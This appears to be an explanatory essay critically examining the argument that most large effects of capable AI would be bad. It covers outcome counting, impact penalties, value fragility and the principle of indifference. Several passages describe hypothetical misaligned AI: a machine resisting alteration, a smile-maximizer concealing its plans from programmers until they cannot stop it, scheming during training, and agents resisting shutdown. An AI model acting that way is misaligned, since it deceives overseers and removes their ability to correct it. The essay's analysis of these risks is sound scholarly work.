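# The counting argument that most large effects of AI would be bad, and why it does not show danger by default

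## What the argument says and the terms it needs

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence, a counting argument is an argument that a result is likely because most of the possibilities have it. The counting argument examined here concerns what a very capable AI system would do to the world. Such a system could change the world in enormously many ways, and people would welcome few of them. Some writers conclude that the system will probably change things for the worse unless somebody does something special to prevent it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

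1. Of all the large effects an agent could have on the world, few are desirable.
2. A very capable AI system will have large effects.
3. So its effects will probably be undesirable.
4. So AI is dangerous by default.

An agent here is anything that chooses actions. A large effect is an outcome that differs greatly from what would have happened if the agent had not acted.

Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2. A bicycle lock with three dials has a thousand settings, only one of which opens it. A stranger who spins the dials will almost certainly fail, but the owner, who knows the combination, will open it on the first try. Similarly, to get from "few large effects are desirable" to "the AI's effects will probably be undesirable", the argument needs a further premise, roughly that the desirable effects are not much likelier than the rest. Short statements of the argument tend to leave this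 premise out. Whether AI developers are more like the owner or the stranger is an open question, and step 1 has no bearing on it.

The counting argument is one of many. AI Impacts, a research group, lists ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, and most of them don't involve counting possibilities. If the counting argument fails, AI may still be dangerous for one of the other reasons.

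### Where the argument comes from

Several parts of the argument appear in work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher then at Oxford, discussed the classic arguments for AI risk in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He wanted them "much more sussed out" before he would urge people to change careers because of them.

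Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, set out the premises of its mission that July in *Four Background Claims*. His case overlaps with the four steps but does not rest on a count. The third claim is that the decisions of highly intelligent AI systems will shape the future, which is close to step 2. The fourth is that such systems "won't be beneficial by default". Soares supports the fourth claim with an example. Suppose programmers build a machine to carry out whatever plans it predicts will lead to a future without cancer. The shortest path it finds may involve kidnapping people for experiments and resisting any attempt to alter the machine, since alterations would slow it down. The worry is about what one particular instruction would lead to, and it would remain even if good futures were plentiful.

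In October 2025 Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that very smart machines could end up "rearranging the world for their own weird purposes", with human deaths as a side effect. This resembles the counting argument's picture of a world changed in ways few people would welcome, but he made his claim conditional on the systems growing much smarter and not ending up trying to do good things. A count of outcomes could then help explain why weird purposes would be deadly, but it would not be the reason to expect such purposes.

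An older source of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of the space of possible minds. In a passage quoted in First Things' *singin the android blues* (2009), Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, asks the reader to imagine a map of all the ways to design a mind, with every human inside a tiny circle in one corner. "Artificial intelligence" names a vastly larger region of this map than "Homo sapiens" does. The essayist took the passage to show the hubris of anyone who sets out to design a benevolent machine.

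Yudkowsky drew a more modest conclusion, that we should not generalise about all possible minds. If a trillion bits are enough to specify a design, there are two to the trillionth power such specifications, and a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. *Mind design space is wide*, a page on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, makes the same point that a claim about every possible AI is much more dubious than a claim about at least one. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will resemble a person, but it leaves open which design a laboratory will produce.

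In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. Like the map of minds, it is a claim about what could exist. The counting argument moves from what could exist to what probably will, and that step needs the missing premise.

### Outcomes, measures and probabilities

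The outcome space of an argument is the set of all the ways the world could turn out that the argument takes into account. Suppose, to begin with, that it contains a finite number of large effects, and give each effect *w* a probability P(*w*). Then the probability that a large effect is good is:

**P(good | large) = [sum of P(*w*) over the good large effects] ÷ [sum of P(*w*) over all large effects]**

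The vertical bar means "given that the effect is". Suppose there are a thousand possible large effects, of which ten are good. If all thousand are equally likely, the formula gives 1%, the fraction of effects that are good. If each good effect is instead a hundred times as likely as each bad one, the answer rises to just over 50%, even though still only ten of the thousand effects are good. If each good effect is a thousand times as likely, the answer is about 91%.

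The probability of a bad effect therefore equals the fraction of effects that are bad if every effect is equally likely, or if good effects are on average as likely as bad ones. Both conditions are claims about probabilities, which a count can't establish. A very lopsided count still helps a defender of the argument, because it shows how much more likely each good effect would have to be than each bad one to make a good outcome likely. If only one effect in a billion were good, making each good effect a hundred times as likely as each bad one would barely change the result.

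There are infinitely many possible outcomes, because even the position of a single atom can vary continuously. "Most" has no clear meaning in an infinite set without a measure, which is a rule that assigns a size to each part of the set. Counting is a measure that works well for finite sets, and area is the natural one for points on a map. Even a good measure of size does not by itself give probabilities. Antarctica has nearly a tenth of the Earth's land but almost none of its people, so anyone who used land area to guess where a stranger lives would guess badly.

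A prior is the probability a person assigns before seeing the particular evidence in question. Someone who knows nothing about how an AI system came about may still want one. One way to fill the gap in step 3 is to use the measure as the prior, so that parts of the outcome space with equal size get equal probability. People who do this usually appeal to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when no reason favours one over another. Evidence about how the system works and who built it may then move the probability a long way from the prior.

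The word "large" needs some care as well. Yudkowsky took up the problem of measuring effects in a talk at Stanford University, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. He wanted a robot to fill a cauldron while changing as little else as possible. One candidate rule compares the world after the robot's action *a* with the world after a "do nothing" action Ø, and adds up the difference in every variable *x*:

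**Impact(*a*) = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(*a*) − xᵢ(Ø)‖**

This is the definition of a large effect given above, in symbols. Yudkowsky presented the rule to show its problems. A robot that cured a patient's cancer while keeping its impact low would have a reason to make sure the patient died anyway. The weather is also chaotic, so a slight disturbance may make it completely different in a year. Once the robot had disturbed it at all, the rule might give it no reason to avoid rearranging the atmosphere's atoms in any other way.

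The second problem makes step 1 of the counting argument look false. If every change to next year's weather makes an effect large, then a sneeze has large effects, but the weather that follows it is on the whole no worse than the weather that would have come without it. AI Impacts records much the same objection to a closely related argument, which infers large risks from large impacts. By that reasoning, perhaps nobody should ever leave the house. It adds that continuing to produce electricity also has large effects compared with stopping, yet nobody counts electricity producers as a threat to human existence for that reason. Step 1 is plausible only if "large" means large in ways that people care about.

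### Four things to count

The four-step argument counts outcomes. Other writers have counted plans, goals or trained neural networks. The missing premise differs from argument to argument, but it always concerns a selection process, meaning whatever makes some possibilities come about more often than others, such as engineering, training or evolution.

| What the argument counts | One item in the count | What makes some items likelier than others |
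|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | One way the whole world could turn out | Everything that shapes the system's actions and their results |
| Plans | One course of action | The way the system searches for plans |
| Goals | One thing a system might aim at | The way people design and train the system |
| Trained networks | One setting of all the numbers in a network | The training method and its data |

A count of outcomes includes many futures that no system would have a reason to bring about. Counting plans excludes some of these, because a plan is meant to achieve something its maker wants. In one version of the argument, we imagine picking a plan at random from all those that would achieve some very demanding aim, and the claim is that most such plans would do terrible damage along the way. This version depends on the premise that a real system's search for plans resembles a random pick, so that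 premise needs to be examined.

Here, a system's goal means what its behaviour is best explained as aiming at. The version of the argument that counts goals says that few possible goals would be good for people if a powerful system pursued them. It usually relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and staying switched on. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review the arguments for catastrophic risk in *Artificial Intelligence*. They object that the goals that ultimately matter are the ones future systems actually have, which "may or may not be typical of goals in general". Human intentions, technical limits and training materials will all constrain those goals. If there are strong reasons to think the goals will still be arbitrary, the three philosophers would like them stated more clearly.

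The word "most" can refer to the AI systems people build or to all possible goals, and a reader can confuse the two without noticing. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by AI Impacts founder Katja Grace, sets out the standard case for AI risk in order to criticise it. One premise is that the future will very likely be bad if most superhuman AI systems that pursue goals have bad ones. "Most" here refers to systems that people will actually have built, so it already reflects every process that selected their goals, which a count of all possible goals does not.

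Counting trained networks requires some idea of how training works. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, often billions. The numbers start out more or less random. Developers run the network on examples and measure its error, for instance how badly it predicted the next word of a text. They then calculate whether raising or lowering each number slightly would reduce the error, and shift all the numbers a little in the direction that helps. Repeating this many times is called gradient descent. In reinforcement learning, a related technique described by Bales and colleagues, the network attempts a task and receives a score called a reward, and the training procedure changes the network to increase its reward on later attempts. The reward is part of the training procedure, and its use in training doesn't settle whether the finished system aims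 at reward, at the task, at something else or at nothing in particular.

Many different settings of a network's numbers can do equally well on the training examples and still behave differently elsewhere. The last of the four counts covers all the networks that do well in training, and its defenders argue that most of them would go on to do something their developers did not want. One possibility is scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. This count stays closest to what developers actually make, but it still depends on which of the settings that fit gradient descent finds. Every training method has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others. Researchers can study that tendency by experiment, which they cannot do with the set of all possible futures.

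### Two meanings of "by default"

Step 4 is the claim that AI is dangerous by default. Writers use "by default" in two senses. It can mean "if nobody makes any effort at safety". MIRI's fourth claim fits this sense, since Soares explained it by saying that developers must solve technical problems "over and above building more powerful and general AI systems". It can also mean "if developers do what they ordinarily do". Yudkowsky used this second sense at Stanford, where he granted that whoever builds an AI will naturally try to point it in a nice direction, and asked why their obvious attempts should fail.

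His answer was a fable, which he did not offer as the likeliest outcome. Programmers build a system to produce smiles, and while it is weak it does so by making people happy. As it grows more capable, it finds the option of injecting them with heroin. The programmers add a penalty for administering drugs, and the system turns to tampering with the brain's own opiates instead. By this time it can predict that the programmers would object, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring until they can no longer stop it. Eventually it fills whole galaxies with microscopic smiling faces. The programmers watch the system and patch the problems they notice. In the version MIRI published, they fail because a powerful search for the maximum of a slightly wrong target leads to a strange outcome. This is an argument for danger in the second sense, and it depends little on the number of bad outcomes.

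The difference matters because the first sense is easy to satisfy. A car built without brakes is dangerous, but that is little evidence of how dangerous ordinary traffic is to a pedestrian. Bales and colleagues acknowledge that developers have ordinary commercial reasons to avoid disasters, but add that good intentions may not be enough if misbehaviour is hard to foresee before a system is in use. Someone who asserts step 4 in the second sense therefore has to show that ordinary practice, including testing and correction, would not make good effects likely enough, and a count of outcomes cannot show this because it contains no information about that practice.

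## Why most large changes to the world would be bad

Step 1 of the counting argument, that few of the large effects an agent could have are desirable, is the easiest of the four steps to believe. Suppose someone keeps ten objects in ten places around a kitchen, with the kettle near a socket and the knives out of a child's reach. With one object in each place, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible arrangements. If 100 of these suit the owner, that is only one in 36,288. About 92% of the arrangements would also be large changes, because they would move at least eight of the ten objects.

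The share falls quickly as the example grows. Twenty objects in twenty places have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements, so even if a billion of them suited the owner, the share would be one in 2.4 billion. The share is so small because a good outcome usually has to meet many requirements at once. If there are thirty independent requirements and half of all outcomes meet each one, about one outcome in a billion meets all thirty. Real requirements overlap, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide, but human life does have many requirements. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out an argument for extinction that relies on this, without endorsing it. The argument is that people depend on their bodies and surroundings, and a powerful system could break down almost any part of these for resources, so enough disruption of any kind would kill them.

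However, the rarity of good arrangements makes a random change harmful only if the kitchen was in good order to begin with. If the ten objects were already in a useless arrangement, a random rearrangement would almost certainly fail to help, but the owner would lose nothing.

### The world is already arranged

The world suits people fairly well compared with a random one. People have spent thousands of years clearing fields, laying pipes and putting knives out of reach, and evolution had already adapted them to the planet's air and temperature. An arbitrary change is therefore likely to undo some of this.

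*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this observation into an algorithm. In its example, Alice tells her household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and relatively few ways of behaving would have left the vase intact, so she probably cares about it. This is a kind of counting argument in reverse. Because good order would rarely arise by accident, finding it is evidence that somebody wanted it.

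The algorithm begins with a guess θ at Alice's preferences, which consists of a weight for each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that Alice usually, though not always, does what is best by those preferences. It then considers every history that could have ended in the state the robot now observes, *s*₀, and adds up their probabilities:

**P(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ), over all histories that end in *s*₀**

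The algorithm adjusts θ to maximize this sum. The robot then acts on a weighted combination of the estimated preferences and its explicit instructions.

In very small simulated worlds, the robot walked through the vase when it had only its instructions, but went round it when it also had the estimated preferences. Where Alice had left two apples in a basket, it picked more apples without being asked. Shah and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that penalises any departure from the initial state. In a room with a moving toy train, a robot following that rule immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place.

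The algorithm failed in a room where the vase stood well away from any route Alice would have taken. She could not have broken it by accident, so its survival was no evidence that she wanted it intact, and the robot walked through it. When the algorithm did not know where Alice had started, it considered more routes and spared the vase. It would also miss people's need for oxygen, since nobody put the oxygen there. The researchers also had to supply the list of features and the rules of each small world. The method in a follow-up paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), needed less of this help and reproduced a physical skill in a simulated body from a single snapshot of that skill.

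This work supports step 1, but it also gives some reason to doubt the rest of the argument, because a machine can observe and learn from the order that makes arbitrary change harmful.

How much would an arbitrary change cost? Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, proposed a scale with two fixed points. "Baseline value", V∅, is what people can expect if nobody deploys the AI. "Orthogonal value", V⊥, is what they can expect from a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences, such as a world whose state changes at random. The AI's performance V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

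**V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅**

One worked example uses a grid of 48 by 48 squares with one spot to seek and another to avoid, both placed at random. Squares near the first are good and squares near the second are equally bad, so a random course of events is worth zero on average. People start close to the good spot and tend to move closer. This makes the baseline value about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from expected improvements. An AI that left people with 3.9 or less would remove at least half of this value.

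Good squares are at least as common as bad ones in this grid, but a random change still makes people worse off on average because they started somewhere better than average. So there are two separate reasons to fear a random change: good states are rare, and we are already in one. Someone defending step 1 can concede that good states are somewhat more common than they claimed and still rely on the second reason.

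Both reasons apply in the same paper's example of the building game Minecraft. If a world has a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block, the number of possible states is about 2.6 billion digits long, and almost none of those states contain anything like a city. Replacing a player's city with a random state would destroy it, but would almost certainly not produce the city the player most detests, which Marklund and colleagues imagine as full of buildings shaped like giant spiders. A typical random outcome is bad because the player loses everything, but a capable enemy could do worse.

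### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that the future as a whole is easier to ruin than a kitchen, which may still be perfectly good with two objects swapped. In *Value is Fragile*, on Read the Sequences, he claimed that losing any one of several parts of human value would be enough to ruin everything: "A single blow and all value shatters." He thought more than one possible blow would do this, though not every one.

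Yudkowsky describes three minds that each lack some part of human values. The first has nearly all of them except boredom, and it might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. The second values the feelings people enjoy, but not the things those feelings are about. It might spend eternity feeling that it had made discoveries or helped a friend without doing either. The third values everything people do apart from conscious experience. It could make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he was unsure whether this is possible. If he is right, good futures are rare even among futures that look good by most tests, which makes the case for step 1 much stronger.

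Katja Grace replied on AI Impacts in 2022 that these examples all set some component of value to zero, which is an odd meaning of "fragile". By the same standard human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a normal face. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but programs that learn from photographs hardly ever do. Grace had looked at many machine-made faces and recalled only one that was seriously wrong. Similarly, someone writing out human values by hand might forget boredom, but a system that learned values from a great many examples would more likely get every component slightly wrong. Grace doubted that this would be a disaster. People's values already differ, and few of us think the future is worthless unless our own particular values shape it.

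This seems to be a good reply to the claim that any miss is fatal, but a weaker reply to step 1, which concerns the share of all outcomes that are good. The region of good futures around the best one could be wide and still be a minute fraction of all outcomes, just as a hundred good arrangements of the kitchen are a minute fraction of 3.6 million. A wider region would let an AI aim less accurately and still reach a good future.

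The comparison to faces also has a problem, because a program that generates faces is built to produce typical ones. A commenter on Grace's earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, objected that a system looking for the highest possible score on its learned model of morality would find and exploit the model's errors. Similarly, the picture that scores highest as a face might look very strange. Grace's comparison therefore works better for systems that imitate people than for systems that maximize some measure. Her later post also argued, without relying on this comparison, that slightly wrong values matter most if an AI takes control suddenly and keeps its values for good. If AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct the errors faster than the influence grows.

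### Penalising every large effect

Some researchers have put step 1 to a modest use that needs no estimate of how likely disaster is. Telling an AI everything it must not do is hard, because the list gets longer as the system gets more powerful. If most large effects are bad, perhaps it is easier to discourage large effects in general. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked out how one might do it:

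1. Give the AI an ordinary goal *u*, such as making paperclips, but cap the score at a level it can nearly reach without much trouble. Otherwise a big enough gain could outweigh any penalty.
2. Choose a world to compare with. Theirs is the one in which the AI never came on. The signal that starts it has to pass along an unreliable wire, so that there are two cases: X, in which the signal arrives, and ¬X, in which it does not.
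3. Describe each possible world by a very long and varied list of quantities, V. Their suggestions include the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates. Two worlds that agree on the whole list count as the same.
4. Find the set of values whose probability depends most on whether the AI came on. The size of that difference is the penalty: **R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|**.
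5. Have the AI maximise **U = *u* − μR**, where the number μ sets how much the penalty matters.

The list is long because an AI could hardly take over the world without changing something on it. The comparison uses probabilities so that the AI is penalized little for accidents. Suppose the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who then votes differently and tips a very close election. The effect is enormous, but the AI could not have predicted it, so the breakfast hardly changes either candidate's chances and the penalty stays small.

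Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged problems with the obvious way to choose μ, which is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. The useful range may be so narrow that a single step skips it, and the AI goes from doing nothing to being dangerous. There may also be no useful range at all, because the mere news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the future of AI research.

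The penalty also blocks large effects that people want. For example, a low-impact AI will not help deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One proposed workaround uses two AIs, each of which works out one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each is designed to consider only the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so its own answer would change nothing. People can then combine the two answers to aim the laser. The workaround requires people to know exactly which large effect they want. That is often a reasonable assumption, and the approach makes sense because it is easier to name one good effect than to list all the bad ones.

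*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that penalties on the size of an AI's effects rely on the world already being arranged to suit people, and that a larger effect can be less harmful than a smaller one. Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant under a penalty for the total mass of waste it releases. If one reaction gives off a lot of harmless oxygen and another gives off a smaller amount of something toxic, the penalty favours the toxic one. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so. Doing nothing is not always a safe standard of comparison either, for instance when the AI is driving a car on a motorway.

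Penalising harm directly, where someone can identify it, may avoid some of these problems. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a test in which agents built on language models did each other favours that sometimes damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, a much smaller loss of helpfulness than a ban on all favours would have caused.

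### Which effects are we counting?

The trouble with these penalties is partly trouble with step 1, because both depend on what "large" means. A purely physical measure is no use, as the example of the weather showed. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tried a measure based on what an agent is still able to do. Let Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) be how well the agent could achieve some other goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and let Ø be doing nothing. Then:

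**Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, Ø)|**

Turner and colleagues picked the other goals at random. In one of their small simulated worlds, an agent without the penalty shoved a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. An agent with the penalty reached its target without doing so, and as few as five random goals were enough to make it this cautious. This is some evidence for step 1, since it suggests that certain large effects are bad for almost any purpose. However, the vertical bars in the formula mean that a gain in ability counts as much as a loss. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that stops people from switching it off gains ability, but it also means that an effect can be large by this measure and still be an improvement.

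Step 1 would be true but uninformative if an effect counted as large only when it disrupted something people rely on. So "large" has to cover changes for the better as well as for the worse, and the claim that most large changes are for the worse rests on the two reasons given earlier.

The count also depends on which effects are treated as different. Suppose each of the ten objects in the kitchen can face forwards or backwards. If the owner doesn't care which, there are 1,024 times as many arrangements and 1,024 times as many good ones, so the share of good arrangements stays the same. If the owner wants them all to face forwards, the share drops to about one in 37 million. If we record only whether the kitchen is tidy, there are two possibilities, and one of them is good. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the share as a probability. It matters less for step 1, because any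 description detailed enough to include most of what people need will make the share of good effects small.

Some large effects would leave people unharmed. Nearly all the matter in the universe is far from people, and an AI could rearrange a distant planet without making anyone on Earth worse off. How common such cases are depends on how we count them. Suppose there is a second set of ten objects in an abandoned house. Only one in 3,628,800 joint arrangements of both sets leaves the kitchen exactly as it was, but half of the changes confined to one of the two buildings do.

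Step 1 looks strongest when we count in the first way, as if the AI would shuffle everything at once, but the second way is usually closer to what agents do. Marklund and colleagues note that an agent pressing buttons at random in Minecraft would almost certainly leave the city about as it was, even though a random state of the game would have no city in it. Most random actions achieve very little. An agent would have to take the whole place apart to get from an orderly state to a typical one, and it would need both the ability and some reason to do so.

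The narrower premise that remains is that very few ways of rearranging the whole human world would be as good for people as what they would have had otherwise. This is hard to deny, but it covers much less than every large effect an agent could have. In particular, it gives little reason to expect harm from changes that alter one thing and leave the rest in place, such as the eradication of smallpox, which saved millions of lives.

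## Why a count of outcomes is not yet a probability

People who go straight from step 1 to step 3 often seem to think that since we have no idea which effect the AI will have, we should treat them all as equally likely. This is the principle of indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that John Maynard Keynes named it in 1921, though he was critical of it.

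### Dice, lotteries and cubes

The principle works very well for dice. A die has six faces, we know of no reason to favour any of them, and each comes up about a sixth of the time. But the philosopher John Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that this has a physical explanation, because people make sure that dice are perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. Lottery organisers similarly use balls of the same size and weight and mix them thoroughly. In these cases we have a positive reason to think the possibilities are equally likely, which is much more than having no reason to think otherwise.

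In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope add that if ordinary coins were unfair, we would use some other household object to make random decisions. So the principle's success in games of chance is poor evidence that it works elsewhere, because people chose equipment for which it works.

Bas van Fraassen's cube factory shows that spreading probability evenly over the possibilities can give different answers depending on how we describe them. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot, and we know nothing else about it. We want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot. If we spread the probability evenly over lengths, the answer is 1/2. But we could just as well describe the cubes by the area of a face, which can be anything up to 1 square foot. A half-foot cube has a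 face of 1/4 of a square foot, so spreading the probability evenly over areas gives 1/4. The same cube has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic foot, and the largest possible volume is 1 cubic foot, so spreading the probability evenly over volumes gives 1/8.

These are three answers to one question about the same cubes. In general, if we spread the probability evenly over the side raised to some positive power *k*, then

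**P(side ≤ ½) = (½)ᵏ**

Length, area and volume are the cases where *k* is 1, 2 and 3. Setting *k* to 10 gives a probability of about one in a thousand, and setting it to 0.1 gives about 93%, so we can get any probability between 0 and 1 by choosing *k*. It would be odd to spread probability evenly over the tenth power of a length, but length, area and volume are all natural choices.

We could answer the question if we knew how the factory worked. If a worker spins a pointer to choose each cube's side length, the answer is 1/2. If a machine releases a random amount of plastic and presses it into a cube, the answer is 1/8.

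In an older puzzle of this kind, Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether we choose the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint at random. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed.

### The kitchen under another description

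The same problem arises in the kitchen with ten objects in ten places. Of its 3,628,800 arrangements, 100 suit the owner, or one in 36,288. Suppose we count tasks instead of arrangements. Six tasks might involve moving most of the objects: tidying up after a party, making the room safe for a toddler, getting ready for a day of baking, searching for a lost ring, clearing the way for a plumber, and playing a prank. The first three end in an arrangement that suits the owner, and the others don't. If all six tasks are equally likely, the chance of a good result is one half.

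To get this answer by assigning probabilities to arrangements, we would have to divide half of the probability equally among the 100 good ones and the other half equally among the remaining 3,628,700. Each good arrangement would then be about 36,000 times as likely as each bad one. This seems extremely biased if we count arrangements, but not if we count tasks.

The second count shows that the figure of one in 36,288 depends on how we describe the outcomes as well as on the kitchen. It doesn't show that the kitchen will be fine, because the list of tasks is arbitrary. Adding pranks would lower the answer, and adding chores would raise it.

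We can't avoid the choice by always counting the most detailed possibilities. That method works for two tossed coins because of how people toss them. One head can come about in two ways, so its probability is 1/2, not the 1/3 we would get by treating "no heads", "one head" and "two heads" as equally likely. But Norton asks us to imagine two coins on display, with no information about how they got there. If they belong to a collector who wants visitors to see both sides, one head and one tail is by far the most likely arrangement.

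Physics has a more surprising example. Suppose each of two particles can be in either of two states, "left" and "right". If they behaved like tossed coins, there would be four equally likely arrangements, and the chance of finding one particle in each state would be 1/2. Swapping two photons, the particles of light, does not make a new arrangement, so photons have only three equally likely arrangements and the chance is 1/3. Two electrons that are otherwise alike can never share a state, so the chance is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no known particles follow the tossed-coin rule, and that nobody could have worked out which rule fits which particle without observing how the particles behave.

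### Infinitely many possibilities

With infinitely many possibilities, there may be no way to give them all the same probability. Computer programs are a good example, since an AI system is a program of some sort. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so we can put all programs in an endless numbered list. Their probabilities must add up to 1. But if each program has the same probability *p*, the total is infinite when *p* is more than zero, and zero when *p* is zero. So under the standard rules of probability, no uniform distribution exists over such a list.

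If we take the fraction of good programs among the first thousand on a list, then the first million, and so on, the value it settles at depends on the order of the list. Suppose there are infinitely many good programs and infinitely many bad ones. If we list one good program after every 999 bad ones, the fraction of good ones settles at 0.1%. If we list the same programs with one bad one after every 999 good ones, it settles at 99.9%. Both lists contain every program exactly once, but only the first supports the claim that most programs are bad.

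We must therefore give some programs more weight than others. For instance, we could give the first program on the list a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A common proposal is to put short programs first, on the grounds that simpler possibilities deserve more weight. However, a program's length depends on the programming language, and a task that takes a thousand lines in one language may be a single command in another. Belrose and Pope note that things with short descriptions will be likely if the language gives short descriptions to likely things. But we would need to know which things are likely before we could choose such a language.

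A defender could object that the part of the universe an AI can reach is finite, and that differences too small to measure don't matter, so the number of outcomes that matter is finite too. That may be so, and it would solve the problem of the endless list, but it would not help with the kitchen example, which was already finite.

### Three responses from philosophers

One response is to reject the principle. If it gives the same cube three different probabilities, perhaps it is false, and we can't get a probability from a count of outcomes without first assigning probabilities to those outcomes. Belrose and Pope take this view and think most philosophers do too.

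Rejecting the principle altogether seems to go too far, though. If a prize is behind one of three doors and we know nothing else, 1/3 is surely the right probability for each door. Michael Huemer (2009) gives another example in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*. A stranger has a playing card in his pocket, and we want the probability that it is the four of clubs. There are 52 cards, so the natural answer is 1/52. Someone could instead reason that the card is a three, a four or something else, and that a four is either a club or not, which makes the answer 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Hardly anyone would accept this. So some ways of dividing up the possibilities are better than others, and Schwarz observes in *Simplicity and indifference* that the hard part is explaining which ones.

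Huemer proposes applying the principle only at the most basic level of explanation. Suppose somebody draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, then makes sure a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The marble's colour explains the state of the lamp, so we should give each colour a probability of 1/3. The lamp is therefore on with probability 1/3, not the 1/2 we would get by mistakenly applying the principle to the lamp's two states.

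Huemer treats a car journey in the same way. Suppose Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours, and we want the probability that she took less than an hour and a half. If we spread the probability evenly over the possible times, the answer is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over her possible average speeds, which run from 50 to 100 miles per hour, the answer is 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because her speed explains how long she took.

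This rule counts against arguing that AI will either be a disaster or not, so the chance is 50%, and against spreading probability evenly over outcomes. Outcomes are very far from the basic level because they depend on what the AI does, which depends on how people built it, just as the arrangement of the kitchen depends on the task.

Another of Huemer's examples suggests a more serious problem with counting whole outcomes. A newly discovered process produces either A or B each time it runs. It has produced A 98 times in a row. How likely is another A? If we begin by giving every possible sequence of results the same probability, the answer is still 1/2, because exactly one sequence continues with A and exactly one continues with B. We would never learn anything from experience. Huemer instead spreads the probability evenly over the underlying chance that the process produces A, because this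 chance explains the results. After *n* As in a row, this gives

**P(another A) = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)**

which for 98 As is 99%.

A complete outcome is in effect a very long sequence of events. Someone who gave every combination of events the same probability would have no reason to expect an AI that had been harmless or harmful for ten years to stay that way tomorrow, or even to expect household objects to stay where they were left. Nobody thinks like this, so few people can really hold the prior that a plain count of outcomes needs.

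Huemer's rule has limits, some of which he admits. We may not know which level is basic. Chemists once explained substances by atoms, before anyone knew that atoms have parts. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, doubts that the rule gives a clear answer even for the cube factory. Smithson also proposes the hypothesis that Huemer's process had a steady chance of producing A until now but will never produce A again. The 98 As fit this hypothesis exactly as well as they fit a chance that stays steady. If we start by giving the two hypotheses equal probability, the chance of another A stays at about one half however many As we have seen. Most of us would give the sudden change much less weight from the start, but we need some reason for this beyond indifference. People disagree in much the same way about whether an AI that has behaved well so far is reliable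 or is waiting for an opportunity.

Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's rule, but they suspect that many people who worry about the goals of AI systems implicitly rely on something like it. These people picture an AI with a "goal slot", which could hold almost any goal, and separate machinery that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. The goal would then explain the AI's behaviour, so it might make sense to be indifferent between goals. Belrose and Pope think the behaviour comes first and that talk of goals is a way of summarising it, in which case the rule gives no reason to be indifferent between goals. Their position is contested in the philosophy of mind. But even if an AI does have a goal slot, its training put the goal there, so by Huemer's rule we should look at the training first.

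A third response is to drop the requirement that a probability be a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who uses single numbers will probably give heads 1/2 in both cases, although they know much more about the first coin. Someone who uses imprecise probabilities has a set of probability functions. These all give heads 1/2 for the fair coin, but for the other coin their values range from 0 to 1.

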